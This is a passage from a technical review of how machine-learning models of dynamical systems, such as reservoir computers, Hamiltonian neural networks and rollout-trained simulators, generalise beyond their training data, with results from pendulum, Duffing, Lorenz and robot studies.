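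All three types of model reproduced the basin they were trained on and failed on the other. When the researchers trained the same architectures on both basins, the statistical error over both was below 0.003, so the models were flexible enough to represent the whole system. When they gave the recurrent network more data from both basins, it soon modeled the whole system well, but adding data from only one basin did not reduce the error in the other. All three types failed in the same way on the system with two chaotic attractors, so even chaotic data from one basin was not enough for the models to learn the dynamics in the other.

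A further experiment showed that training can move a network away from a correct solution. Göring and colleagues took 20 recurrent networks that had learned both Duffing basins and retrained each one 20 times on data from only one basin. The error hardly changed in that basin but rose about 20-fold in the other.

To explain this, they looked at how the training loss changes around the correct solution. A network of this size has 504 adjustable parameters, so training can move it in 504 independent directions. The table gives averages over five networks.

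| Shape of the loss in a direction | Data from both basins | Data from one basin |
|---|---|---|
| Curves upwards | 172 | 103 |
| Flat | 182 | 311 |
| Curves downwards | 150 | 90 |

Removing the second basin's data leaves many more flat directions, along which the model's parameters can change without affecting the fit to the remaining data. Training can drift along these directions, which can destroy the second attractor.

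The initial weights used in training also tend to make the second attractor harder to find. Göring and colleagues found that recurrent networks with random weights all had a single resting state when the weights were as small as researchers normally make them. Larger initial weights produced more attractors but made the networks almost impossible to train.

The other tendency is for gradient descent to settle in wide minima, where the parameters can move further before the loss rises by a set amount, here 5%. Networks that had learned both basins sat in narrower minima than networks that had learned only one, even when the researchers measured the loss on the same single trajectory. In most machine learning, settling in wide minima is thought to help generalisation, but here it favours the model with the missing attractor.

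These explanations fit the recurrent network, but they cannot fully account for the failure, because the reservoir computer also failed this test and is not trained by gradient descent.

### A reservoir computer that found the other basin

A reservoir computer contains a large network, the reservoir, whose connections the user sets at random and never changes. At each step, the nodes combine their own previous values r with the current input u:

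next r = (1 − λ)r + λ tanh(W r + W_in u + b)

W holds the connections between nodes, W_in holds the connections from the input, b contains a random constant for each node, and λ sets how quickly old values fade. The prediction, W_out r, is a weighted sum of the node values. Training adjusts only the weights in W_out, using ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a small penalty on the size of the weights. This problem has an exact solution, so training needs no gradual search that could drift away from it.

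During training, the input is the true recording. To make a forecast, the user first feeds in a short stretch of true observations so that the nodes reach suitable values, then starts the rollout by replacing the input with the model's own output.

Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, trained a reservoir of just 75 nodes on ten Duffing trajectories, all of which settled at the left-hand resting state. They drew the starting positions and velocities from between −10 and 10. Each training trajectory covered five time units, and each forecast began with ten observations covering a tenth of a time unit. Of 36 sampled forecasts from both basins, 35 settled at the correct resting state. The model correctly predicted the right-hand resting state even though that state was absent from its training data.

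The researchers then gave the reservoir only the oscillator's position and tested it on a grid of 22,500 starts. Most of its errors lay close to the boundary between the basins. In repeated trials with new random reservoirs and training starts, reservoirs trained on one basin did about as well as those trained on both, as long as the training starts extended to about 7 or more.

The success depended on the range of training starts. With starts between −8 and 8 or between −6 and 6, the reservoir still predicted the second resting state but sent some distant starts to the wrong state or to one that does not exist. With starts between −4 and 4, it missed the true right-hand state at 3.16 and predicted a false one near 1.1. Adding more trajectories from a narrow range did not solve the problem. Accuracy also fell when test starts lay far beyond the training starts, even for reservoirs trained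 on both basins.

A magnetic pendulum provided a harder test. An iron bob swings above three magnets at the corners of a triangle and comes to rest over one of them. The basins, the sets of initial conditions that lead to each magnet, interweave so finely that small errors often change the outcome. Norton and colleagues trained a reservoir of 2,500 nodes on 100 trajectories that all ended at the same magnet, then tested it from 90,000 initial conditions. It predicted the correct magnet for about 67% of them, compared with 47% for guessing the magnet nearest to the bob when the forecast began. Only nine forecasts ended at an attractor that the real pendulum does not have.

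The reservoir needed a longer stretch of true motion for this result. Its accuracy was 67% with 100 observations but 54% with 25. Near one of the unseen magnets, it also wrongly predicted that the bob would circle in a small loop instead of stopping. Norton and colleagues counted this as correct because the loop stayed within a set distance of the magnet. It would be a failure under the topological error, because a loop is the wrong kind of attractor.

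### Why the theorem and the success are compatible

The theorem proves that some wrong models fit the training basin perfectly, but not that every training method will produce one. In the one-variable example, the data are consistent with a right-hand resting state at any r, but a method biased toward a single simple formula would correctly give r = 1. Norton and colleagues accept that the rule in one region does not determine the rule in another, and conclude that their reservoir must have some helpful built-in bias.

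The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the preference comes from ridge regression, which favours small output weights and perhaps therefore simpler rules. This explanation is usually applied to models with more weights than data points, whereas the Duffing reservoir had 75 weights for each output and nearly 5,000 time steps to fit. The penalty could still matter for combinations of weights that the data barely constrain.

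The shape of the basins may explain more. An unseen basin can lie close to states covered by the training data. For example, a Duffing oscillator released from rest at x = 6 passes the right-hand resting state at a speed of about 4.7 and settles on the left, so its starting point belongs to the left-hand basin despite being well to the right. With starts up to 10, some training trajectories would have crossed the right-hand side in this way. The training data lacked the slower states that settle there but included states around them. Measured by distance, part of the test was therefore closer to interpolation than extrapolation. This would explain why the reservoir failed when the training starts were restricted to a smaller area.

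It may also help explain why the reservoir computer of Göring and colleagues failed on the same equations. They tested initial conditions from a region of position and velocity with an area of 40. If their training trajectories also started there, the starting points covered a smaller area than the square from −4 to 4, which has an area of 64 and where the other reservoir also failed.

The two reservoirs also differed in other ways. The one that failed had 500 nodes, no penalty on the weights, four training trajectories instead of ten, and a single true state to start each forecast. The single starting state cannot fully explain the failure, because the same reservoir worked well after training on both basins. Finding out which difference matters would require changing them one at a time.

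### Does symmetry do the work?

Both systems on which Norton and colleagues succeeded are symmetric. Reversing the signs of position and velocity leaves the Duffing equations unchanged, so the right-hand basin is the left-hand one rotated by half a turn. A model with the same symmetry that learned the dynamics in one basin would also reproduce them in the other, without any data from it.

Some reservoirs have this symmetry. The tanh function changes sign when its input does, so a reservoir without the constants b gives exactly opposite predictions for opposite inputs. If it were trained on one Duffing basin, it would automatically produce the other. But Norton and colleagues include random constants of similar size to the inputs to break this symmetry. They also shift the data so that the training mean is zero, and the mean of trajectories that settle on the left may not be the centre of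 symmetry.

The magnetic pendulum is stronger evidence against this explanation. It is symmetric under a third of a turn, not under a reversal of signs, so the symmetry of tanh would not generate the missing basins. The reservoir also didn't learn the pendulum's symmetry exactly, since it predicted that the pendulum would come to rest at two magnets but move in a small loop at the third. Symmetry is also not sufficient, because all three types of model that Göring and colleagues tested failed on the same symmetric Duffing system.

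Symmetry could still help indirectly. If the same simple forces act everywhere, a model biased toward simple rules is likely to be right in places where it has no data. A test on an asymmetric system would show how much symmetry matters. For example, adding a constant push of 0.5 to the Duffing equation moves the resting states to −2.9 and 3.4, so neither basin is a copy of the other. Until someone runs such a test, the reservoir results show that a model can recover an unseen basin, but not that it is likely to do so for a system nobody understands.

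### Predicting past a tipping point

A model can also be tested outside its training range by changing a control parameter of the system, such as a flow rate or a temperature, instead of the initial condition. As the parameter changes, the system's long-run behaviour may switch from rest to oscillation or chaos at some value, called a tipping point or bifurcation. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) train on recordings from one side of a tipping point and predict the behaviour on the other.

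Their models learn many related systems at once. All the systems share most of the network, and each has a small number of learned values, called features, that adjust its weights:

weights for one system = shared weights + feature × shared adjustment

The features often follow the true control parameter. To predict a new regime, the researchers fit a curve that gives the feature for each parameter value, extend it to the new regime's value and run the network with the resulting feature. They need to know that value, but they don't need recordings from the new regime.

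Earlier models of this type predicted new regimes poorly, and Trede and colleagues trace this to three mismatches with real systems. First, a physical parameter usually acts through one or two terms, while a learned feature adjusts every weight. In the Lorenz system, for example, the parameter ρ appears in one entry of the Jacobian. The unwanted adjustments may be harmless within the training range, but they grow in proportion to the feature and can eventually create false tipping points. The remedy is a penalty that pushes most adjustments to zero and a limit on how many independent patterns they can form.

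A single feature also ties the position of a resting state to its stability. Take the simple model

dx/dt = −(1 + l)x + (1 + 3l)

where l is the feature. Its resting state is at (1 + 3l)/(1 + l), which is 1 when l = 0, 2 when l = 1 and never more than 3, however large l becomes. In the Lorenz system, the resting states keep moving outwards as the square root of ρ − 1, while the Jacobian entry changes in direct proportion to ρ. No single feature can follow both for long. Trede and colleagues therefore use feature splitting, which assigns one feature to the weights that affect the Jacobian and another to those that only shift the motion. In the simple model, the two l's become separate numbers, and the resting state can move freely.

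The remaining mismatch affects only next-state models. If a quantity decays as dx/dt = −px, each step of length Δt multiplies it by e^(−pΔt), which is nonlinear in p, but the model's weights change linearly with p. With Δt = 0.1, the line 1 − pΔt gives 0.900 at p = 1, close to the true 0.905. At p = 25 it gives −1.5 instead of 0.08, so repeated predictions grow without bound. In one variable, a feature that varies nonlinearly with p could correct this, but with several variables each entry of the Jacobian may need a different curve.

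No remedy is offered for this mismatch, but it leads to a bound on how far to trust the extrapolation. If the model's Jacobian is Ĵ₀ + lĴ₁ and I is the identity matrix, the largest neglected term is approximately

R(l) = ½(Ĵ₀ − I + lĴ₁)²

The reliable range is the set of features for which the size of R stays below a user-chosen tolerance. In the decay example, R is (pΔt)²/2, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows p up to about 1.4, and halving the time step doubles that limit. The bound assumes the model has learned the straight-line part correctly, and it does not cover the other two mismatches.

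Trede and colleagues tested their remedies on two systems and trained ten models for each setting.

| | Selkov system | Lorenz system |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values in training | b from 0.8 to 1.1, all leading to rest | ρ from 5 to 22.5, all leading to rest |
| Parameter values in the test | b from 0.3 to 0.8 | ρ from 22.5 to 35 |
| What changes | Oscillation begins, then stops again | Chaos begins |
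| What helped | Feature splitting | The penalty and limit, best combined with splitting |

In the Selkov system, which describes an oscillating chemical reaction, models with split features predicted both the start and the end of the oscillation as the parameter b falls. Giving a model two ordinary features did not have the same effect. According to the equations, the oscillation starts at b = 0.79 and stops at b = 0.42. The first value is just below the training range, but the second is farther below it than the range is wide, which makes it the more impressive prediction. Feature splitting also suits this system unusually well, because b is only an added constant in the equations and so does not appear in the Jacobian.

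In the Lorenz system, ordinary models failed at ρ of about 24, where chaos begins. At ρ = 29, a next-state model with the penalty and limit reproduced the chaotic attractor, while one without them settled to a steady state. The training data may have contained some sign of this chaos, since Lorenz trajectories can behave chaotically for some time before settling when ρ is above about 14.

Both systems have only two or three variables, and their parameters enter the equations in direct proportion, as the method assumes. The method also relies on a trend across 15 or 16 training systems, and recordings from a single basin contain no comparable trend. The Lorenz models' training trajectories started at random across a wide region that includes the basins of both resting states, so the models did not have to predict the dynamics of an unseen basin.

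## Does built-in physics help outside the training range?

A model built from a library of candidate terms can predict behavior in regions without data, but only if the library contains the right terms. Physical laws are broader assumptions. An engineer can know that a frictionless machine conserves energy without knowing its equations of motion. Researchers have built several such laws into neural networks. How much a law helps in unfamiliar states depends on what the network still has to learn and whether the real system obeys the law.

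### Learning an energy function instead of the motion

A Hamiltonian neural network (HNN) is a rate-of-change model that does not predict the rates directly. It takes the state as positions q and momenta p and returns a single number, an energy-like quantity Ĥ. The gradients of Ĥ then give the motion through Hamilton's equations, a nineteenth-century reformulation of Newton's laws:

dq/dt = ∂Ĥ/∂p
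dp/dt = −∂Ĥ/∂q

For a frictionless pendulum whose mass, length and gravity all equal 1, the true energy is H = ½p² + (1 − cos q). Hamilton's equations then give dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −sin q, the pendulum's equations of motion. Training compares the gradients of the learned energy Ĥ with recorded rates of change of q and p, so the data don't need to include energies.

The chain rule shows how Ĥ changes along a rollout:

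dĤ/dt = (∂Ĥ/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂Ĥ/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂Ĥ/∂q)(∂Ĥ/∂p) − (∂Ĥ/∂p)(∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0

Apart from small integrator errors, every HNN therefore conserves Ĥ, even one with random weights. It conserves the true energy H only to the extent that Ĥ matches H. Suppose a network trained on small swings has learned Ĥ = ½p² + ½q², which gives the fitted rule "acceleration = −θ" from earlier. If the pendulum is released at 2 radians, Ĥ stays at 2 throughout the swing, but the true energy rises from 1.42 at the release to 2 at the bottom, an increase of 41%.

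*Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) introduced the HNN and compared it with an ordinary network. On a frictionless spring, the two had almost the same test loss (0.036 and 0.037), but the ordinary network's energy error over a rollout was about 450 times the HNN's. On a simulated pendulum, it was less than twice the HNN's. The test trajectories had the same range of energies as the training ones, so these results are evidence about long rollouts, not about unfamiliar starting states.

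### Is energy conservation the reason?

*Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether energy conservation explains the HNN's success. It compared HNNs with neural ODEs, which learn the rates of change directly, on pendulums with several links, some rigid and some springy. The rollouts were 20 times as long as those in training. HNNs had lower rollout errors, but at a given rollout error they conserved the true energy no better than neural ODEs did.

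Their mathematics explains how this can happen. Let e be the error in a model's rate of change. The true part of the rate leaves H unchanged, so along a rollout

dH/dt = ∇H · e

where ∇H is the gradient of the true energy. After a time T, the energy error is at most T times the largest e times the largest ∇H, whatever the architecture. Conserving Ĥ would give a tighter limit if Ĥ were close to H everywhere, but training matches only their gradients. A small error in a slope can add up to a large error in height over a long distance.

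HNNs also preserve area in the plane of position and momentum. A patch of starting states may change shape as the states move, but its area stays the same. Gruver and colleagues trained neural ODEs with a penalty for violating the condition that ensures this. The penalty hardly improved long rollouts, even when the networks came very close to satisfying the condition.

Second-order structure did help. It fixes the rule that position changes at the rate given by velocity, so the network only has to predict acceleration. Many Hamiltonian neural networks (HNNs) include this structure because they learn kinetic and potential energy separately. When Gruver and colleagues added it to a neural ODE, most of the HNN's advantage disappeared. The HNN still did better on rigid pendulums described by their angles, where the formula for energy is much simpler than the one for the accelerations and so is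 easier to learn. With springy links in ordinary x and y coordinates, the two formulas are about equally complicated, and the gap vanished. On a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, however, the plain neural ODE did best.

### A comparison with the same integrator

Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) ran a narrower comparison in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*. They gave an HNN and a plain network the same pendulum data, nearly the same number of parameters (8,577 and 8,642) and the same fourth-order Runge–Kutta integrator. They trained five copies of each on 70 trajectories lasting 10 time units, then tested them on rollouts of up to 100 time units, or about 16 swings. The table gives averages over the five copies.

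| Time | Squared trajectory error, plain (millionths) | Squared trajectory error, HNN (millionths) | Largest energy error, plain (thousandths) | Largest energy error, HNN (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 251 | 55 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3,490 | 221 | 9.1 | 0.22 |

At time 100, the plain networks' energy error was 42 times the HNN's. Their squared trajectory error was 15.8 times the HNN's, which corresponds to about four times the distance from the true trajectory. The trajectory ratio is uncertain because the standard deviation of the plain networks' errors was 5,230 millionths, larger than their mean. For example, one plain network with a squared error of 12,800 millionths and four with 1,200 would give roughly the same mean and standard deviation, but the error of those four would be only about five times the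 HNN average.

Kemunto and colleagues also divided the test trajectories into three groups by energy and measured the energy error at time 10. The plain network's error was 3.3 times the HNN's in the lowest-energy group (swings of about 17° to 32°) and 5.7 times in the highest (about 49° to 81°). The HNN's advantage grew as the motion became less like that of a simple spring. All these swings came from the same random draw as the training data, so the result does not show what happens at energies beyond the training range.

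The HNN also needed enough data to outperform the plain network. Its squared error in the rates of change was twice the plain network's with eight training trajectories, but a third of the plain network's with 16. This may help explain the results of Ross and Heinonen, whose models also had only eight training trajectories. From new starting states, their neural ODE had a median error of 0.48 on the pendulum, compared with 0.91 for the HNN, and it also did slightly better than the HNN on the two harder systems. They suggest that the HNN did worse because the data were noisy and sparsely sampled, and because it did not separate kinetic from potential energy.

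### How far do the two studies disagree?

Both studies found that HNNs had lower rollout errors than plain networks, but they differ on whether an HNN conserves energy better than a plain network with a similar rollout error. In the table, the plain network at time 50 and the HNN at time 100 have similar trajectory errors (251 and 221), yet the HNN's energy error is 21 times smaller. On this pendulum, architecture clearly affected energy error in a way that the single line found by Gruver and colleagues would not predict.

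The pendulum's simplicity probably explains much of the difference. An HNN keeps the pendulum on a curve of constant Ĥ. For a swinging pendulum that curve is a closed loop, so the model returns to the same states on every swing and its error in the true energy repeats instead of accumulating. The remaining error is mostly in timing. Kemunto and colleagues found that Ĥ differed from H by at most 0.0002 over the square of starting states, which is about the level where the HNN's energy error stopped growing. With more variables, the states that share one value of Ĥ form a large surface, and a rollout can move across it to states where Ĥ and H differ more.

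Their second system, the Kepler problem, fits this account. A planet orbits a star in three dimensions, so its state has six variables. The HNN's energy error rose from 0.009 at time 1 to 0.042 at time 10 instead of levelling off early. By then the planet had completed between one and two orbits, and the error was roughly a tenth of a typical orbit's energy. The HNN still did better than the plain network, which had 8.0 times the energy error, 5.5 times the squared trajectory error and 4.2 times the error in angular momentum. Neither model conserves angular momentum by design.

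Kemunto and colleagues did not test a plain network with second-order structure, so we don't know how much of the gap that structure would close. Their HNN had no second-order structure either, because it learned a single unrestricted energy function. Its advantage must have come from something else, such as energy being easier to learn than motion, or the energy function producing closed loops. Second-order structure may matter most in complicated machines, and the energy function in simple ones.

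### Starting with more energy than the training data

The clearest tests outside the training range come from Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning Through Local Energy Decomposition*. They compared four models, all of which have Hamiltonian structure of some kind:

- a standard HNN
- SympNet, a next-state model whose every step preserves areas in the state space
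- FS-HNN, which learns separate energy functions for fast and slow motion
- their own LM-HNN, which learns kinetic and potential energy separately and builds each from small functions of a few variables

Each model was trained on a limited range of energies, then tested on rollouts starting from higher-energy states. The error is the squared error at the last step divided by the variance of the true trajectory, so a prediction unrelated to the truth scores about 2. In each cell, the number before the arrow is the error for new starting states within the training range, and the number after it is the error for starting states outside that range.

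| System | Training energy | Test energy | HNN | SympNet | FS-HNN | LM-HNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.05–4 | 6 and 8 | 0.00003 → 1.3 | 0.03 → 1.0 | < 0.00001 → 0.61 | < 0.00001 → < 0.00001 |
| Double pendulum | 0.5–5 | 7 and 9 | 0.04 → 1.7 | 1.7 → 3.5 | 0.02 → 2.2 | < 0.00001 → < 0.00001 |
| Chain, standard springs | 0.05–2 per mass | 2.5 and 3 per mass | 0.20 → 1.8 | 0.06 → 1.8 | 0.01 → 2.2 | 0.005 → 0.07 |
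| Chain, Toda springs | 0.05–2 per mass | 2.5 and 3 per mass | 0.70 → 1.7 | 0.17 → 1.9 | 0.26 → 2.3 | 0.007 → 0.01 |
| Chain, Morse springs | 0.05–2 per mass | 2.5 and 3 per mass | 0.51 → 1.2 | 0.13 → 1.5 | 0.21 → 1.9 | 0.002 → 0.005 |
| Fast–slow oscillator | 0.04–2.48 | Starting states × 1.5 | 0.009 → 0.48 | 1.3 → 1.9 | 0.002 → 2.7 | 0.002 → 0.14 |

Each chain is a line of eight masses joined by nonlinear springs. The last row is a weaker test than the others because multiplying the starting states by 1.5 put only 9 of the 30 above the largest training energy. The other 21 had larger swings than before, but at energies that the training data covered.

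On the pendulum, the standard HNN's predictions went from almost perfect to useless, even though the model had Hamilton's equations built in at every energy. Those equations give the motion for a known energy function, but they don't determine how that function continues where there are no data.

LM-HNN succeeded on the pendulum because its design left almost nothing to extrapolate. A pendulum with an energy above 2 goes over the top, so the training data already contained every angle. Only the speed was new: the momentum reaches 2.8 in training and 4 in the test. LM-HNN does not learn how energy depends on momentum, because its kinetic energy has the fixed form

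kinetic energy = ½ · (learned function of the angle) · p²

Both of LM-HNN's learned functions take only the angle as input, so even at higher energies their inputs stay within the range covered in training. The standard HNN received the same angle information but had to learn the dependence on momentum from data, and what it learned did not hold outside the training range. In the double pendulum, each of LM-HNN's learned functions likewise depends on one angle or on the difference between the two, and the training energies were high enough to cover all values of these inputs.

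The chains required some extrapolation, because more energy stretches individual springs further. LM-HNN's error rose 13-fold on the chain with standard springs, but stayed far below the other models' errors. Its small functions help because a state of the whole chain can be new even when the stretch of each spring is familiar. Two altered versions that kept the Hamiltonian structure did worse on this chain in tests within the training range. Replacing the small functions with networks that take the whole state raised the error from 0.005 to 0.055, and merging kinetic and potential energy raised it to 0.038.

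Li and colleagues did not include a network without built-in physics, so their table cannot show whether the standard HNN extrapolates better than one. It does show that Hamiltonian structure alone is not enough for extrapolation. The kinetic-energy formula let LM-HNN extrapolate to new speeds, much as the correct cubic term let SINDy extrapolate to an unseen basin. In both cases, someone had to know the formula beforehand.

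A test with a changed parameter supports the same conclusion. Choi (2026), in *Extrapolating the emergence of Hamiltonian chaos with random-feature Hamiltonian neural networks*, trained two kinds of HNN on four families of frictionless systems at parameter values where most motion is regular, then tested them at values where much of it becomes chaotic. In the Hénon–Heiles family, the training values ran from 0.4 to 0.7 and the most distant test was at 1.1. At a fixed energy, raising the parameter from 0.7 to 1.1 is equivalent to giving the standard system about 2.5 times as much energy. Conventional HNNs predicted motion that was too regular, even when Choi averaged 20 of them. An HNN with fixed random inner layers and output weights fitted by ridge regression reproduced the spread of chaos. Both kinds had Hamiltonian structure and the same kind of training data, so the difference came from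 how each energy function continued beyond the training values.

### A model can obey a law and still be wrong

Some constraints hold exactly however far a test goes from the training range. In *Physics-Constrained Neural Flow Maps for Long-Horizon Prediction of Spin Dynamics*, Feng, Yuan and Lin (2026) modelled the direction of magnetisation in a tiny magnet driven by an electric current. The state is a three-component vector of length 1. At each step, the network predicts a change to this vector. The program removes the part of the change that points along the vector, adds the rest and rescales the result to length 1.

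Feng and colleagues trained the model with driving strengths from 0.03 to 0.08 and tested it from just above 0.08 to 0.10, over 222 steps. The average error rose about 6.1-fold, from 0.00425 to 0.0259, while the arrow's length stayed correct to about one part in ten million. At a strength of 0.10, the predicted arrow settled in the wrong direction. Fixing the arrow's length prevents errors in length but not in direction. Like Choi, they changed a parameter rather than the starting state, which was the same in every trajectory.

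The comparison model was an LSTM trained without the length constraint. Its error was five times as large as the constrained model's within the training range but slightly smaller outside it (0.0216 against 0.0259), even though its arrows were up to several per cent too long or too short. The difference outside the range is small compared with the variation between training runs, and the LSTM also received the whole earlier history as input. Still, a tester who checked only the length would have ranked the two models wrongly for the stronger current, or at least been far too confident in the ranking.

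The same limit applies to preserving area, or volume when there are more variables. *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) builds this property into a model that turns video frames into a compact internal state and predicts how it changes. Without it, a small contraction can go unnoticed in training and ruin a long rollout. Shrinking by 1% per step leaves 92% of the volume after the 8 steps used in training, but only about 60% after 50. Preserving volume prevents this collapse but does not limit the error, because a group of states can stretch in one direction while shrinking in another.

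Yalovetzky and colleagues compared three predictors that used the same internal state on five simulated systems. At long horizons, the volume-preserving predictor was the most accurate for position on four systems and for velocity on three. At short horizons, the unconstrained predictors were more accurate on two systems. An existing model without the constraint, but with a richer way of processing the video, outperformed all three on four of the five systems, so the quality of the input could matter more than the constraint.

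### When the built-in law is false

Real machines have friction, which a Hamiltonian model of the kind described so far cannot represent. In the state space of a pendulum with friction coefficient ρ, the area of any region of states shrinks as e^(−ρt), and all trajectories eventually come to rest. An area-preserving model cannot shrink a region of starting states to a point, so it has no attractors, and its pendulum swings forever from any release angle. It would fail at every starting state on the topological error described earlier.

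Even weak friction matters over a long rollout. With ρ = 0.01 in the units used above, leaving friction out makes the acceleration wrong by only 1% of the speed, an error that noisy one-step data could easily hide. But after 100 time units, a pendulum making small swings has lost 63% of its energy, while the conservative model has lost none.

Greydanus and colleagues ran into this problem in their first paper. On a recording of a real pendulum with slight friction, the HNN's test loss was 0.0060, almost three times the ordinary network's 0.0022. But its energy error over the rollout was 28 times smaller, because the ordinary network's mistakes changed the energy far more than friction did. A slightly false law can therefore be better than none for a short prediction. The test covered only the last fifth of one recording, which is too little to show when leaving out friction would cause the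 larger error.

Stronger violations of the built-in assumptions remove the benefit. Gruver and colleagues trained models on simulated walking and hopping robots, which have motors and feet that strike the ground. The HNNs did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot and struggled to fit even the training data. Neural ODEs with second-order structure, which builds in the rule that position changes at the rate given by velocity, did much better than either. That rule remains true with motors, friction and drag, which may explain why it was the safer assumption.

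One remedy is to give the energy function time as an extra input. *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026) reports that an HNN can then learn a simple damped system, provided its momentum input is the generalised momentum. For steady damping, this is the ordinary momentum multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with time, which makes long predictions harder to trust. With a damping rate of 0.1, the factor is 2.7 after 10 time units and 148 after 50, so a model trained on the first 10 units must extrapolate a steeply growing function to predict the next 40.

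Another remedy is to add a separate term for friction. If that term can be any function, it may also account for forces that belong in the energy function, or even add energy. According to *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026), the 2022 "dissipative HNN" had this weakness because nothing forced its friction term to remove energy. Its developers did, however, test it at friction coefficients absent from training.

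Seabourne and Cicirello (2026), in *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, restrict the term instead. Their model uses velocities in place of momenta and computes

friction force = −D · velocity

where D is a learned matrix that depends on position and velocity. They construct D so that the force always opposes the motion and takes energy out. The force is also zero when nothing moves, so it cannot stand in for gravity or a spring. On a real double pendulum and a six-jointed industrial robot, the model predicted better than earlier Lagrangian networks, which are close relatives of HNNs. It was competitive with an unrestricted network and generalised better to unseen states, especially when training data were scarce. Even this flexible form of friction leaves something out. It cannot represent a joint that sticks until the push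 is strong enough, because that force depends on the joint's recent history as well as its current state.

Testers can check whether a built-in law is false before they have data from outside the training range. If a constrained model fits the training data clearly worse than an unconstrained one, as the HNN did on the real pendulum, the constraint is suspect. Detecting weak friction takes a longer check, such as comparing the heights of the first and last swings in a recording. If the swings shrink, a model that conserves energy will eventually fail, even from a starting state in the middle of its training range.

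## Does training on a model's own predictions help?

Whereas built-in physics changes a model's form, other remedies change only its training, to include the kind of inputs the model will receive in a rollout.

Under teacher forcing, every training input is a recorded state, but in a rollout the later inputs are the model's own predictions, each slightly wrong. Suppose every recording shows a frictionless pendulum released at exactly 29°. All the recorded states lie on one closed curve, and a predicted state with slightly too much energy lies off it. Teacher forcing therefore gives the model no examples of what happens next from such a state.

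### Scoring whole rollouts

Rollout training starts from a recorded state and runs the model for several steps on its own output. It compares each prediction with the recorded state at that time and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. In the notation of the error recursion, the error after two steps is ε₁ + J₁ε₀. Because the loss depends on the Jacobian J₁, training can reduce the loss by making J₁ damp ε₀ or by making ε₁ cancel J₁ε₀.

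To adjust a weight, the program calculates how it affects the loss. A weight affects the second prediction directly, and also indirectly by changing the first prediction, which is the second one's input. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) compares training with and without the indirect effect. The researchers trained over 400 networks to correct coarse numerical simulations of a chaotic wave equation and two fluid flows. Rollout training with only the direct effect cut the average error by 33% compared with one-step training. Including the indirect effect brought the cut to about 48%. (The researchers also call this a 92% improvement, which fits if the one-step networks' error was 1.92 times as large.)

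Longer training rollouts help only up to a point. On the wave equation, where a Lyapunov time is about 12 steps, accuracy worsened when training rollouts exceeded 6 steps without the indirect effect, or 18 steps with it. The indirect effect contains products of Jacobians, which in a chaotic system grow with rollout length until they destabilise training. A network with random initial weights can diverge sooner, so developers often begin with one-step training and lengthen the rollouts in stages.

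*TRACE* (2026), a simulator of granular materials, uses a variant of this method. It first trains the model on single steps. It then runs the model on its own predictions for a while, so that errors build up as they would in use, and scores only the steps that follow.

### Adding noise to the inputs

Adding noise to the training inputs also teaches a model to handle imperfect states, and it takes less computation than training on the model's own predictions. In *Learned Coarse Models for Efficient Turbulence Simulation*, Stachenfeld, Fielding and colleagues (2021) add random noise to each input state but keep the true next state as the target, so the model learns to correct small errors. Their simulators were generally unstable until the researchers tuned the amount of noise and the length of the time step.

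Noise can fill in the missing directions that Floryan identified. In the earlier example, the weight on a variable that was always zero stayed at 1.3. With noise, that variable takes small non-zero values while its target remains zero, so training pushes the weight towards zero.

This damping makes one-step predictions somewhat less accurate. Suppose a variable has a standard deviation of 1 and the true rule leaves it unchanged. With input noise of standard deviation 0.1, the best linear fit multiplies the input by 0.99 instead of 1. Errors then shrink by 1% per step, but the prediction from an exact input of 1 is off by 0.01.

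*TRACE* describes adding noise as only a partial remedy, because the noise consists of small independent disturbances, while a model's own errors are correlated in space and time. For example, a pendulum model that runs slightly fast makes an error in the same direction on every swing. *FeelWorld* (2026), which predicts what a robot will see and touch, combines the methods by adding a rollout loss to the teacher-forcing loss and putting noise on the predicted states.

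### Penalising amplification directly

Ainslie and colleagues propose a stability-promoting loss that uses the model's Jacobian instead of running a rollout. At each training state, the loss multiplies the model's one-step error by the Jacobian to approximate what that error will become one step later, and penalises the size of the result. It also keeps the ordinary one-step penalty. Because the old and new errors are penalised separately, they cannot cancel as they can in a two-step rollout loss.

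Ainslie and colleagues tested the loss on Fourier neural operators with three integrators, again on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Over the first 100 steps, the error grew roughly as a power of the number of steps. The new loss lowered the exponent from 0.956 to 0.916 with Euler's method, from 0.998 to 0.965 with RK4 and from 0.946 to 0.927 with the third integrator. This reduced the growth from the first step to the hundredth by 8–17%, a modest gain. The largest eigenvalue hardly changed, so they conclude that the accumulated errors point less towards the directions that the model amplifies most. Several models trained this way, mainly perceptrons, still became unstable in the longest rollouts because their one-step errors remained large.

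### A ranking that reverses with the horizon

The clearest evidence that the best training method depends on the prediction horizon comes from a model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Singh rebuilt the dynamics model of the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for this robot. It reads the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state, which is 45 numbers, including joint angles, speeds and torques. Its developers trained it on eight-step rollouts and reported that this worked better than teacher forcing. Before training, Singh checked that the rebuilt model gave exactly the same outputs, losses and gradients as the released code.

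Singh split the ten recorded episodes into five pairs and used each pair to test three rollout-trained and three teacher-forced models, all trained on the other eight episodes. At 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, the rollout-trained models had the lower error on all ten episodes, and the teacher-forced models' average error was 5.9 times as large. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would have the lower error on all ten episodes by chance about once in 512 trials. That calculation treats the episodes as independent, although the models for different pairs shared most of their training data.

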